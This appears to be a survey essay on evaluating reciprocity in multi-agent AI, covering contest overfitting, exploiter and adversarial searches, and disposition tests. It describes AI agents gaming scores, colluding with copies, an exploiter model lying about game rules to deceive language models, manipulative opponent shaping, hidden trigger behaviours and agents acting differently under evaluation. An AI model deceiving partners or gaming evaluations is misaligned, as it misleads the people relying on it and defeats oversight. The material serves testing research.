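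In the prisoner's dilemma, the contest winner's agents collect red resources, which stand for defecting, whenever they can see any. Otherwise they collect green ones, which stand for cooperating. They then interact with the nearest player. Their behavior doesn't depend on what a partner has done in the past, so the winner was not a reciprocator in this game. It didn't do well in the game either, but made up for this elsewhere.

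Two other leading teams wrote that they wanted to cooperate with focal players and defect against background ones. One could not tell from the images which players were which, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate. The other fixed each agent as a cooperator or a defector at the start of its life. Of the five entries the appendix describes, only one had an explicit rule for responding to a partner's defections in this game. After repeated defections, it switched permanently to defecting.

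The public scenarios gave teams little reason to build more forgiving agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the background players were unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and grim reciprocators, which retaliate permanently after one, two or three defections. None of them returns to cooperation after defecting, so making agents forgive could not have raised a team's score in these scenarios.

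Some entries took advantage of reciprocators. In one Clean Up scenario, the background players start cleaning the river if a focal player does. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, got a background player to start cleaning, and then ate apples while it worked. According to the appendix, this isn't necessarily antisocial, since somebody is still cleaning. But the agents used a partner's reciprocity without returning it.

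Trivedi and colleagues found that, among the top 12 submissions, high focal returns often came with poor returns for the background players. The problem was worst for hard-coded entries. In one recorded game, two focal agents removed the only background player and then shared the territory.

### What did the score reward?

The contest's score left out what the background players earned, and this omission can favour defection even when the test includes a reciprocator. Suppose an agent plays the ten-round prisoner's dilemma equally often with always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used throughout, the average points per game are:

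| Agent's strategy | Agent | Partners | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 23.0 | 24.7 | 47.7 |
| Always defect | 24.7 | 6.3 | 31.0 |

If agents are ranked only by their own points, the strategy "always defect" comes first. An agent that could recognise its own copies would score even higher in a resident scenario, because it could cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. Replacing the three partners with new ones of the same kinds would leave this ranking unchanged.

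Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest:

- Hard-coded rules overfitted to the focal score more than learned policies did. The organisers had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for hand-written ones.
- Ranking teams on each substrate separately would have kept them from winning by excelling in only a few. The top two teams did very badly in some substrates. The final scenarios may also have resembled the public ones more than the organisers expected, so future contests need more variety.
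- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than one.

The held-out scenarios resembled the public ones partly by design, since the organisers built both from the same classes. This made the test fairer to entrants but limited what it could show about agents' behaviour with unfamiliar kinds of partner.

A year earlier, Agapiou and colleagues had already proposed measuring the background players' returns as a secondary metric, to detect harm that the focal score misses. They kept focal return as the main score because it is easy to interpret and works across the whole suite. The total reward of all players, by contrast, is uninformative in zero-sum games because it is always zero.

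The table shows that the choice of a second measure matters. If the tester adds the partners' points to the agent's, always cooperate ranks first, because a defector scores so many points against it. Tit-for-tat ranks second in both rankings. It is the sole strategy in the table to pass only if the tester keeps the two figures separate and sets a minimum for each, such as 22 points for the agent and 20 for its partners. Even then, grim trigger would pass with the same figures, because the suite doesn't test forgiveness.

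### Can the scores reveal what the agents are good at?

An average score doesn't show why an entry did well. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for an explanation in the pattern of scores across the 51 final scenarios. It uses measurement layouts, statistical models that infer an agent's abilities from its scores and the demands of each task.

The organisers had labelled which of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, were present in each scenario. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands and kept only those associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a task harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions, teaching, coping with time pressure, dealing with newcomers, and being a visitor.

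For each entry, the model estimates an ability θⱼ for every demand j, and a single "base chance" ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1. With δⱼ equal to 1 if the scenario has demand j and 0 if it does not, the predicted score is the product of seven factors:

predicted score = ∏ⱼ [ (1 − δⱼ) ρ + δⱼ θⱼ ]

Because the factors multiply, a weakness in one required ability lowers the whole prediction. The researchers fitted a separate model to 80% of each entry's scores and tested its predictions on the other 20%.

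The winning team's best entry had a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. One lower-ranked entry had 0.806 and 0.834. The formula turns these estimates into the following predictions:

| Entry | No demands present | Only reciprocity demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Lower-ranked entry | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The small difference in base chance matters because the formula can apply it seven times. The winner has the advantage in scenarios with none of these demands, but loses it in scenarios that require reciprocity.

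Higher-scoring entries in the contest tended to have higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocating and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. Several learned entries showed the same pattern, so hard-coding can't fully explain it. General competence, such as finding the shortest path to a resource, could also produce it without any attempt to exploit the test.

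For most entries, the models behind these profiles predicted the withheld scores better than the entry's average did. Some standard machine-learning predictors were slightly more accurate, but they don't estimate abilities. No method predicted well for several entries, and the researchers interpreted profiles only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives similar results for an earlier layout, which used substrates and a few other labels. Its mean squared error over eight entries was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the average score and 0.012 for the best predictor.

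The estimates have other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, so the estimates can be imprecise. The winner's forgiveness, for example, could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.97. The model also leaves out substrates. If many of the scenarios that demand reciprocity belong to games in which the winner's rules were poor, its low reciprocity estimate may partly reflect those rules. The paper also covers only one suite.

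The model's estimate of "reciprocity" is based on the focal players' rewards in scenarios labelled as demanding reciprocity, not on whether those players returned cooperation or forgave. An agent that got reciprocators to clean the river and then stopped cleaning could receive a high estimate. The profiles are therefore better evidence of large differences that were not visible in the contest's average score than of which entries reciprocated.

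### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor for language-model agents in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In Concordia, agents describe in words what they want to do, and a "game master", also run by a language model, decides what happens.

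The five substrates were a reality show with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, a group of friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance. The organisers designed them so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. All entries used the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. Teams wrote only the code around the model, which handled things like memory and planning.

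In the contest, 197 participants made 878 submission attempts. During development, each could submit once a day and see an automated score. The organisers then tested the final agents of 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher during development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues say this may indicate overfitting to particular scenarios. Teams could have overfitted by watching the public leaderboard and adjusting their strategies to match what seemed to be working. But the background players in development were all open to cooperation, while some in the final were not, and participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation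 model partway through. The drop in scores doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

The ranking also depended on the partners. After the main evaluation, the five best entries and the baseline played one another. The agent that had ranked first came last of the six by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. The former leader still fell to fourth under three other ways of ranking the same games. With so few agents, some of this could be noise, but success with the organisers' partners clearly did not reliably predict success with the other finalists.

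Some teams again tried to recognise their own agents. One added a mechanism for detecting clones, to encourage cooperation among identical agents. Another tried to identify potential colluders and changed strategy depending on whether it found any. They ranked 20th and 23rd by Elo out of 26, including the baseline. The new scenarios may have rewarded this less, or a small language model may be bad at recognising its copies in conversation, but two entries are too few to tell which.

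### Would a better suite solve the problem?

Much of what went wrong in 2023 looks fixable. The organisers could have published the background players' returns, ranked each substrate separately, written more varied scenarios and kept the 12 practice scenarios out of the final. None of these changes requires new theory, and several of the failures were easy to see once somebody watched the games.

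The opposing view is that designers will overfit any fixed suite, because they will look for whatever raises the new score. Some evidence supports this. Entrants built agents to recognise their own side in 2004, 2023 and 2024, although the games, partners and scoring rules all differed. The 2024 organisers knew what had happened the year before, yet participants still reported a large drop in performance between development and the final test.

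Some scores are easier to exploit than others. Optimisation favours agents that pass the test without being reciprocators only if they score higher than reciprocators or are easier to find. Under the score used in 2023, an agent could gain by mistreating a background player. A score that measures whether the agent does what a reciprocator would do in each situation can remove that reward, because mistreating a cooperative partner lowers the score.

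Knowing the partners in a suite would still be an advantage. An agent could learn to reciprocate only with the kinds of partner it has met, and a designer who receives enough feedback could produce such an agent without intending to. On this point, the sceptics are right about fixed suites. A published suite is useful for development, but the final test needs new partners, which should also differ in kind. Adding fifty more grim reciprocators to the 2023 test, for example, would not have given any team a reason to build an agent that forgives.

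## Which partners do suites leave out, and does searching for the worst one close the gap?

The partners in a small suite usually follow one rule from the first round to the last, never make mistakes and respond only to the agent. Six kinds of partner that break this pattern are often missing, and each would test something different:

| Missing partner | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Makes occasional mistakes | Whether the agent resumes cooperation after an accidental defection |
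| Defects rarely | Whether the agent withdraws cooperation over small offences |
| Changes strategy late | Whether the agent still responds after a long run of cooperation |
| Learns during play | Whether the agent retaliates clearly and promptly enough to teach a partner to cooperate |
| Shapes the agent's learning | Whether an agent that keeps learning goes on reciprocating |
| Retaliates against third parties | Whether the agent responds to how the partner treats it, or to any defection it sees |

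Even tit-for-tat does worse when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until the game ends or another mistake breaks the pattern. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A tester who includes a partner that sometimes defects by accident has to decide whether tit-for-tat forgives enough to pass.

A partner can also defect too rarely to provoke a response. An agent playing tit for two tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Against a partner that always defects, it starts defecting in round three, so an ordinary suite would show it withdrawing cooperation. But a partner that defects every second round never provokes it, and averages 4 points a round to the agent's 1.5.

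Late changes in a partner's behavior are just as easy to miss, especially in short games. If an agent stopped checking its partner after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner that cooperated for 15 rounds and then defected for five would earn 25 points in those five rounds, and the agent would earn none.

A two-player suite can't include a partner that retaliates against third parties. Suppose the agent sees its partner defect against a third player who had defected first. The partner has always cooperated with the agent, so a reciprocator should keep cooperating with it.

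Adding these six types would improve most suites, but the list contains only weaknesses that people have already thought of.

### Writing tests for unusual partners

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried to cover unusual cases systematically in the kitchen game Overcooked. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an unusual input and checks that the program handles it correctly.

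Their tests were of three kinds:

- Tests of states put the agent in an unusual situation that it should handle in the same way whoever its partner is, such as a finished soup left on a counter.
- Tests of partners required a response to what the partner was doing, such as moving aside for one that insisted on delivering its soup.
- Tests of memory used partners that stood still or moved at random. The agent had to work this out from the history and take over their tasks.

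The researchers wrote tests for situations they thought of, then found more situations by watching and playing with trained agents. They varied details such as where the players stood, because a learned agent's behaviour can depend on things that shouldn't matter.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. The tests also revealed differences that average reward had hidden. Starting the training games from situations recorded in human play generally raised test scores, but average reward with a separate set of partners stayed level or fell. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated human raised average reward significantly but hardly changed test scores. Knott and colleagues think reward probably rose because the partners used to measure it were a similar mixture.

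An agent could score well on the memory tests with little memory. A hand-designed planning program that kept almost no record of the game scored 75% on them, more than the trained agents, which did have memory. Likewise, a tester who labels a test "forgiveness" should check that an agent can't pass it without forgiving.

Knott and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't mean an agent is robust, because the tests can't cover every situation. They also discarded situations with no single obviously correct response. A reciprocity tester who did the same would lose some of the most useful cases, such as a single defection that looks like a mistake, after which an agent could reasonably retaliate once or let it pass. The researchers suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable responses.

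### How does an exploiter search for a weakness?

A tester can train a difficult partner instead of imagining one. An exploiter is a partner trained to gain as much as it can from one fixed agent. The tester stops the agent from learning, pairs it with a new learner, and rewards the learner only for its own points. Because the agent no longer changes, the learner can treat it as part of the environment and find out by trial and error what works against it.

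The exploiter's average payoff shows that at least one partner can earn that much from the agent. A better exploiter might earn more, so the figure is a lower bound on what the best possible partner would get. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best possible partner can be worked out by hand:

| Agent | The best partner earns | The agent earns with that partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 0 |
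| Tit for two tats | 42 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 27 |
| Grim trigger | 32 | 27 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 |

A perfect exploiter would quickly expose the first two agents. It would also score 32 points against tit-for-tat, 2 more than from mutual cooperation, by defecting in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. A tester therefore has to decide in advance how much an exploiter may gain before the agent fails.

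A low exploiter payoff does not by itself show that an agent reciprocates. Always-defect gives the exploiter the lowest payoff, and grim trigger does exactly as well as tit-for-tat. The search for an exploiter selects partners that profit, and provoking grim trigger early in the game is unprofitable, so the search does not favor partners that would reveal that grim trigger never forgives.

The usual definition of exploitability doesn't carry over to social dilemmas either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines it as how much the best opponent earns above the game's minimax value, the result under perfect play. This works in Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself only 1 point a round, so a partner that earns 3 by cooperating with tit-for-tat would count as exploiting it.

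### What if the partner can ruin the game for anyone?

A tester could reward the searching partner for lowering the agent's payoff instead of raising its own. Knott and colleagues point out the problem with this in cooperative games. In Overcooked, an unrestricted adversary can stand in front of the delivery counter so that nobody ever scores, and the agent's score of zero doesn't measure how well it played. Constant defection has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because no agent can earn more than 10 points against it in ten rounds.

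The solution is to compare the agent's payoff with that of a best response to the same partner, as the Overcooked toolkit described earlier does. If the adversary blocks the counter, both payoffs are zero and the agent has no shortfall. If the tester trains a strategy to stand in for the best response and it turns out poor, the tester will underestimate the shortfall.

In a social dilemma, however, this comparison has the same problem as the toolkit's scores, because the best response may exploit the partner:

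| Partner over ten rounds | Most any strategy can earn | Tit-for-tat earns | Grim trigger earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Defects only in round three | 46 | 29 | 41 |

The comparison works well for the defector, against which tit-for-tat falls only 1 point short. But it also penalises forgiveness, since tit-for-tat falls 17 points short against the partner that defects once, while grim trigger falls only 5 short.

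As before, the remedy is to measure the agent against the tester's definition of reciprocity, giving the adversary a point for each round in which the agent departs from it. If the definition is tit-for-tat, the partner that defects once would score 6 against grim trigger, which defects in rounds five to ten when tit-for-tat would cooperate. No partner could score against tit-for-tat itself, however low it drove the payoffs. The tester has to say which moves are acceptable after every history, but can allow more than one where the right response is unclear. A search with this reward could also find failures to forgive, which an ordinary exploiter isn't rewarded for finding.

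### Exploiters against trained language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used exploiters to test agents that they had trained to reciprocate. They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model maximising its own reward, made language models from several families greedy. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, with a method called Advantage Alignment. It gives the agent's move in round t the following credit:

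credit = Aₜ + βγ Bₜ Σₖ₌₁ᵗ⁻¹ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ

Aₜ and Bₜ measure how much better the game went for the agent and its partner from round t onwards than in comparable games. γ is a number below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help the partner, but if it has been doing badly, training discourages those moves. The method needs the partner's rewards only during training.

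The researchers tested the agents in three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, but with the moves renamed A and B to make the model less likely to recognise it. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values the coins more. Each player sends a message about its hand and then says how many coins it wants. Their combined score is highest if they tell the truth and give every coin to the player who values it more.

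The average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split were as follows. The cooperators learned from the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors learned only from their own:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
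| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The agents lost little to defectors, whereas cooperators lost a lot. The agents also seem to have taken advantage of cooperators, which a reciprocator should not do. But these results are averages over eight training runs, two of which produced agents that played greedily. If those two treated cooperators as the defectors did, the other six earned about 43 points on average and their partners earned about 44. The apparent exploitation may therefore come entirely from the two greedy agents. In Split No-Comm, the agents also earned more than their cooperator partners, 134 points to 102.7.

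The researchers then trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The exploiter began to profit in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps, and it sometimes learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Another exploiter learned to deceive GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, in the same way. Both OpenAI models were using little reasoning, so the result may not hold for stronger models or when these two reason for longer.

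Exploiters trained against the Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating instead. This is considerably better evidence than the payoffs with fixed partners, because the exploiters could adjust to each agent. Exploiters did succeed against the two OpenAI models, which shows that the method can find a weakness when there is one. But the exploiters all learned by the same basic algorithm, and Piche and colleagues say that they have no worst-case guarantee. The result also covers only one model family, because training a second, Olmo 3, failed in all three runs.

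### Can a partner lead a learning agent astray?

Training an exploiter against a frozen agent can't show what would happen if the agent kept learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to influence how their partners learn, which researchers call opponent shaping.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round game to increase its own reward. The other, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games, to increase its total reward over the series. It also received a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn moves that lowered its reward in one game but changed its partner in a way that raised the shaper's reward later.

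In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, each earning 1.00 point a round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and the ordinary learner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level that still kept the learner cooperating, and slowly reduced its cooperation further until it defected almost all the time. The learner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, but it had learned to cooperate with a shaper that almost never cooperated.

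Shapers succeeded whether the learners initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not produce the same effect, so the shapers' advantage did not come from that information alone.

Shaping can also make the partner better off. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting together, a shaper raised both players' average rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation, its partner's average reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

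The exploited learners were not reciprocators. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not train them to reciprocate, and each saw only the last round's moves. The experiment shows that learning from a partner can leave an agent worse off than ignoring that partner would, but not whether an agent that starts out reciprocating is equally vulnerable. To find out, a tester would have to leave the agent's learning on, pair it with a shaper for several updates, and then repeat the original suite.

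### What happened when researchers searched for exploits in Go?

The longest record of repeated searches against one agent comes from Go. KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses in it that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited, though many professionals and enthusiasts had used it for years.

The adversary was trained on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it, and it could use KataGo's network when planning.

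The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It got the program to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Anyone who stopped testing there could have concluded that the rule fixed the problem.

A second search, run against the patched program, found another weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary beat the unpatched program in more than 97% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. But the adversary lost to human amateurs, so it was beating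 KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not by playing well.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own training on examples of the attack. In the second, they alternated between training a new adversary and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. Third, they replaced KataGo's usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer, which is better suited to connecting distant parts of the board. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The win rates with about 65,000 positions per move were:

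| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the adversaries that the programs had trained against, but new variations on the ring attack still succeeded. Tseng and colleagues also found an adversary that won in a different way, by getting KataGo to give up two stones for no reason. They had trained this adversary starting from an early version of the older one, to encourage it to explore.

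The defences did make attacks harder. In *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust.

Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Starting from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed, the original adversary beat a conventional network in 70% of games and the combined one in only 24%. But they did not train a new adversary against the combined network. Given how the earlier defences fared, the drop is good evidence that the combined network better resists the old attack, but very weak evidence that it would resist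 new ones.

### What does a failed search show?

A single partner that exploits an agent is enough to refute the claim that the agent reciprocates with every partner it could meet. This holds only if the partner gains because the agent fails to reciprocate and not, for example, because the partner defects in the last round. If a search finds no such partner, one may still exist.

The more likely a search was to find a weakness if the agent had one, the more its failure to find one should reassure the tester. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a weakness. If the search would find it 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 29%, but if the search would find it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 49%.

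Some weaknesses are very hard for a learner to find. For example, a trigger agent might switch from tit-for-tat to always cooperating after a particular 20-move opening. A partner that knew the sequence could then earn 5 points a round by defecting. But a learner gets no extra reward for playing part of the sequence correctly, so nothing guides it toward the rest. It also soon learns that defecting against tit-for-tat lowers its total score, which makes it less likely to try the sequence by chance.

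A search can also miss a weakness if it ends too early. The exploiter that Piche and colleagues trained against GPT-5 nano began to profit after about 150 steps. If they had stopped after 100, they would have found no weakness. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost, and another run might have taken more or fewer steps.

Testers can measure how sensitive a search is by planting weaknesses in copies of the agent and checking whether the exploiter finds them, much as software engineers plant bugs to evaluate test suites. If the exploiter finds a six-move trigger but misses a ten-move one, the tester has a rough idea of its limits. This estimate applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones, and the agent may have other kinds that nobody thought to plant.

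Using several kinds of search also helps, because different methods tend to find different weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent does badly. It doesn't need to train an exploiter. A partner test could combine a method like this with exploiters that start from different points and learn by different algorithms. The search should also continue after the first success. In Go, researchers found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick.

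Finding a successful exploiter provides little evidence about the population claim, since partners like it may be very rare, but they may not stay rare once people know about the weakness. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their online games. Other players have since used similar attacks against several Go programs. A failure rate estimated from ordinary opponents before the discovery would have been accurate for the opponents KataGo faced then, but not necessarily for those it faced once players knew the attack.

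## Does a record of reciprocal behaviour show a reciprocal disposition?

A record lists only what happened, whereas a claim that an agent has a reciprocal disposition also covers counterfactual partners, meaning those it could have met but never did. The claim implies, for example, that if a partner had defected in round seven instead of round three, the agent would have retaliated in round eight and cooperated again once the partner did. A good record can therefore miss a weakness, as it did with the Go program KataGo, which had excellent results against ordinary opponents for years although the ring attack could have beaten it all that time.

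### When is it true that an agent would forgive?

The simple conditional analysis defines a disposition by what would happen under a certain condition. A glass is fragile if and only if it would break if somebody struck it. Likewise, an agent is disposed to forgive if and only if it would resume cooperating if a partner defected and then returned to cooperation. This analysis would suit testers well, because each test game brings about one such condition and shows what the agent then does.

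Few philosophers still accept the analysis in this form, because of counterexamples that they call masks, finks and mimics.

A mask keeps a disposition from showing. In Mark Johnston's example, a glass with packing inside it is still fragile but would not break if dropped. Likewise, the formatting errors mentioned earlier, which the software records as defections, can make a forgiving language model look unforgiving.

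A fink is something that changes an object's disposition at the moment the disposition is tested. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is now dead. Similarly, suppose an agent always cooperates, but its operator loads a retaliating version as soon as a partner defects. The agent would pass every test of retaliation, although the version playing before the defection had no tendency to retaliate.

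A mimic makes something respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. David Lewis described a foam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because a man who hates the noise it makes would come and tear it apart. Similarly, if an agent crashes in every round of a game and the software fills in its missing moves, first with cooperation and then with whatever the partner did last, the record will show perfect tit-for-tat.

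Lewis repaired the analysis by requiring, roughly, that the object have some intrinsic property that would, if the object kept it, combine with the stimulus to cause the response. This handles Martin's wire, since a wire that kept the properties it has while dead would carry no current. Masks remain a problem. In an agent, the property would be something in its code or trained weights, which a list of moves doesn't show.

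The cause of reciprocal behaviour matters because it determines the conditions under which the behaviour stops. If the operator goes home, or a programmer fixes the crash, the next partner will be treated differently. Somebody who only wants a cooperative partner might not care about the cause if the operator is always on duty, because the agent and the operator together do reciprocate.

A claim about a disposition is also weaker than the general claim in one respect, because it allows exceptions. A fragile glass can survive a fall. By the same standard, many people would say that a trigger agent is disposed to reciprocate, with one odd exception. This standard is sensible for glasses, but less so for an agent whose partner can learn the exception and produce it in every game.

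### What else could produce a passing record?

Plenty of agents without a reciprocal disposition would pass an ordinary suite, even without a crash or a watchful operator. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do, and notes that propensities are sometimes called dispositions. An agent may pass because of a capability, a propensity, or the lack of some other capability. Four explanations for a pass deserve their own tests.

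**Self-interest.** An agent that cares only about its own points will cooperate for as long as retaliation would cost it more than it gains by defecting. Suppose that its partner plays tit-for-tat and that after each round there is a fixed chance of another. The best reply is then always one of three strategies. With the usual payoffs, their expected totals are:

| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Alternate, starting with defection | Always defect |
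|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |
| 50% | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

A self-interested agent that can do this calculation switches at two-thirds, cooperating at 90% and defecting at 50%, whereas a reciprocator cooperates at both. An even simpler test is to tell the agent that its partner cannot retaliate, or which round is the last.

A language model was probably trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, including accounts of tit-for-tat winning Axelrod's tournaments. To separate recall from reciprocity, the tester can change either the game's description or its payoffs while keeping the other fixed. If the move labelled "cooperate" now harms the partner, a reciprocator should choose moves by their effect, while an agent reciting the literature will choose them by their labels. Renaming the moves, as Piche and colleagues did, helps, but a model could still recognise the textbook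 payoffs.

An agent may leave a trusting partner alone because it never works out that it could do better. Against a partner that always cooperates for ten rounds, reciprocating earns 30 points and defecting earns 50. The tester can instruct the agent to earn as much as possible and see whether it gets close to 50. If it does, but earns only 30 without that instruction, lack of skill doesn't explain the lower score. If it can't, the 30 points are very little evidence about its disposition, and a more capable successor may behave quite differently.

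**Evaluation awareness.** The agent may reciprocate because something about the situation resembles a test. To check for this, the tester should vary the signs of a test while keeping the game the same. This is much harder to do well than the other three checks, because the tester may not know which signs the agent responds to.

A tester also needs the result of the skill test to interpret the result of the self-interest test. An agent that ignores the chance of another round might be a sincere reciprocator, or it might not understand what that chance implies.

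### Would it be better to measure the parts?

Cecilia Elena Tilli makes a broader case against relying on such games in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, she argues, is weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world:

- The games are too simple to generalise from. Complex scenarios have the opposite problem, because it becomes hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
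- The behaviour of language models depends heavily on framing that has nothing to do with the structure of the game, and the classic games are likely to be in their training data.
- Current models are not very strategic, so their "cooperation" may not reflect any strategic intention and could give false reassurance.
- Models may recognise the scenario as an evaluation, especially when it looks nothing like the work they normally do.

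The point about strategic skill weakens as models improve, which Tilli expected. But a more strategic model is presumably also better at working out that it is being tested, so inferring its disposition from its behaviour would still be difficult, for a different reason.

Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behaviour down into component capabilities and propensities. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions, and separately measure the degree to which a given agent has it. Her five clusters of properties cover motivation, modelling of oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategy. Several properties are directly relevant to reciprocity, such as how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, how easily others can exploit it, and how much it discounts future rewards.

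Suppose separate tests establish that an agent cares only about its own points and has a discount factor of 0.8, meaning that it values a point in the next round at 80% of a point now. With a 90% chance of another round, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of a point now. This is above the two-thirds threshold, so the agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat. With an 80% chance, it is worth 0.64, and the agent should stop cooperating. The tester can predict this without running a game with an 80% chance of another round.

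Focusing on one property also lets the tester use many different tasks, some of which may be harder to recognise as evaluations. But each measurement is still an inference from a finite number of tasks, so the original problem also applies to measuring a single property. Tilli also acknowledges that leaving out or badly defining a key property might make earlier analysis obsolete. She would therefore keep simulated games to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

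Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, want more effort put into observing behaviour itself. They do not discuss Tilli, but they share her suspicion of outcomes taken alone. In their opening example, two negotiators win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They write M(π) for the score of a policy π and φ(π) for the property of interest. If two policies have the same M but different φ, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test B, derived from the agent's sequences of actions, should give different results whenever φ differs.

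No finite set of games separates tit-for-tat from all the trigger agents, so tests cannot rule out every rival policy, but they can reasonably aim to rule out a short list. Cherep and colleagues recommend changing one feature of an environment at a time to see what an agent's choices depend on, as the tests of self-interest and memory do. They cite a case from robotics in which simple oscillators that ignored their sensors were competitive with learned walking controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added sensor noise, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillators kept working.

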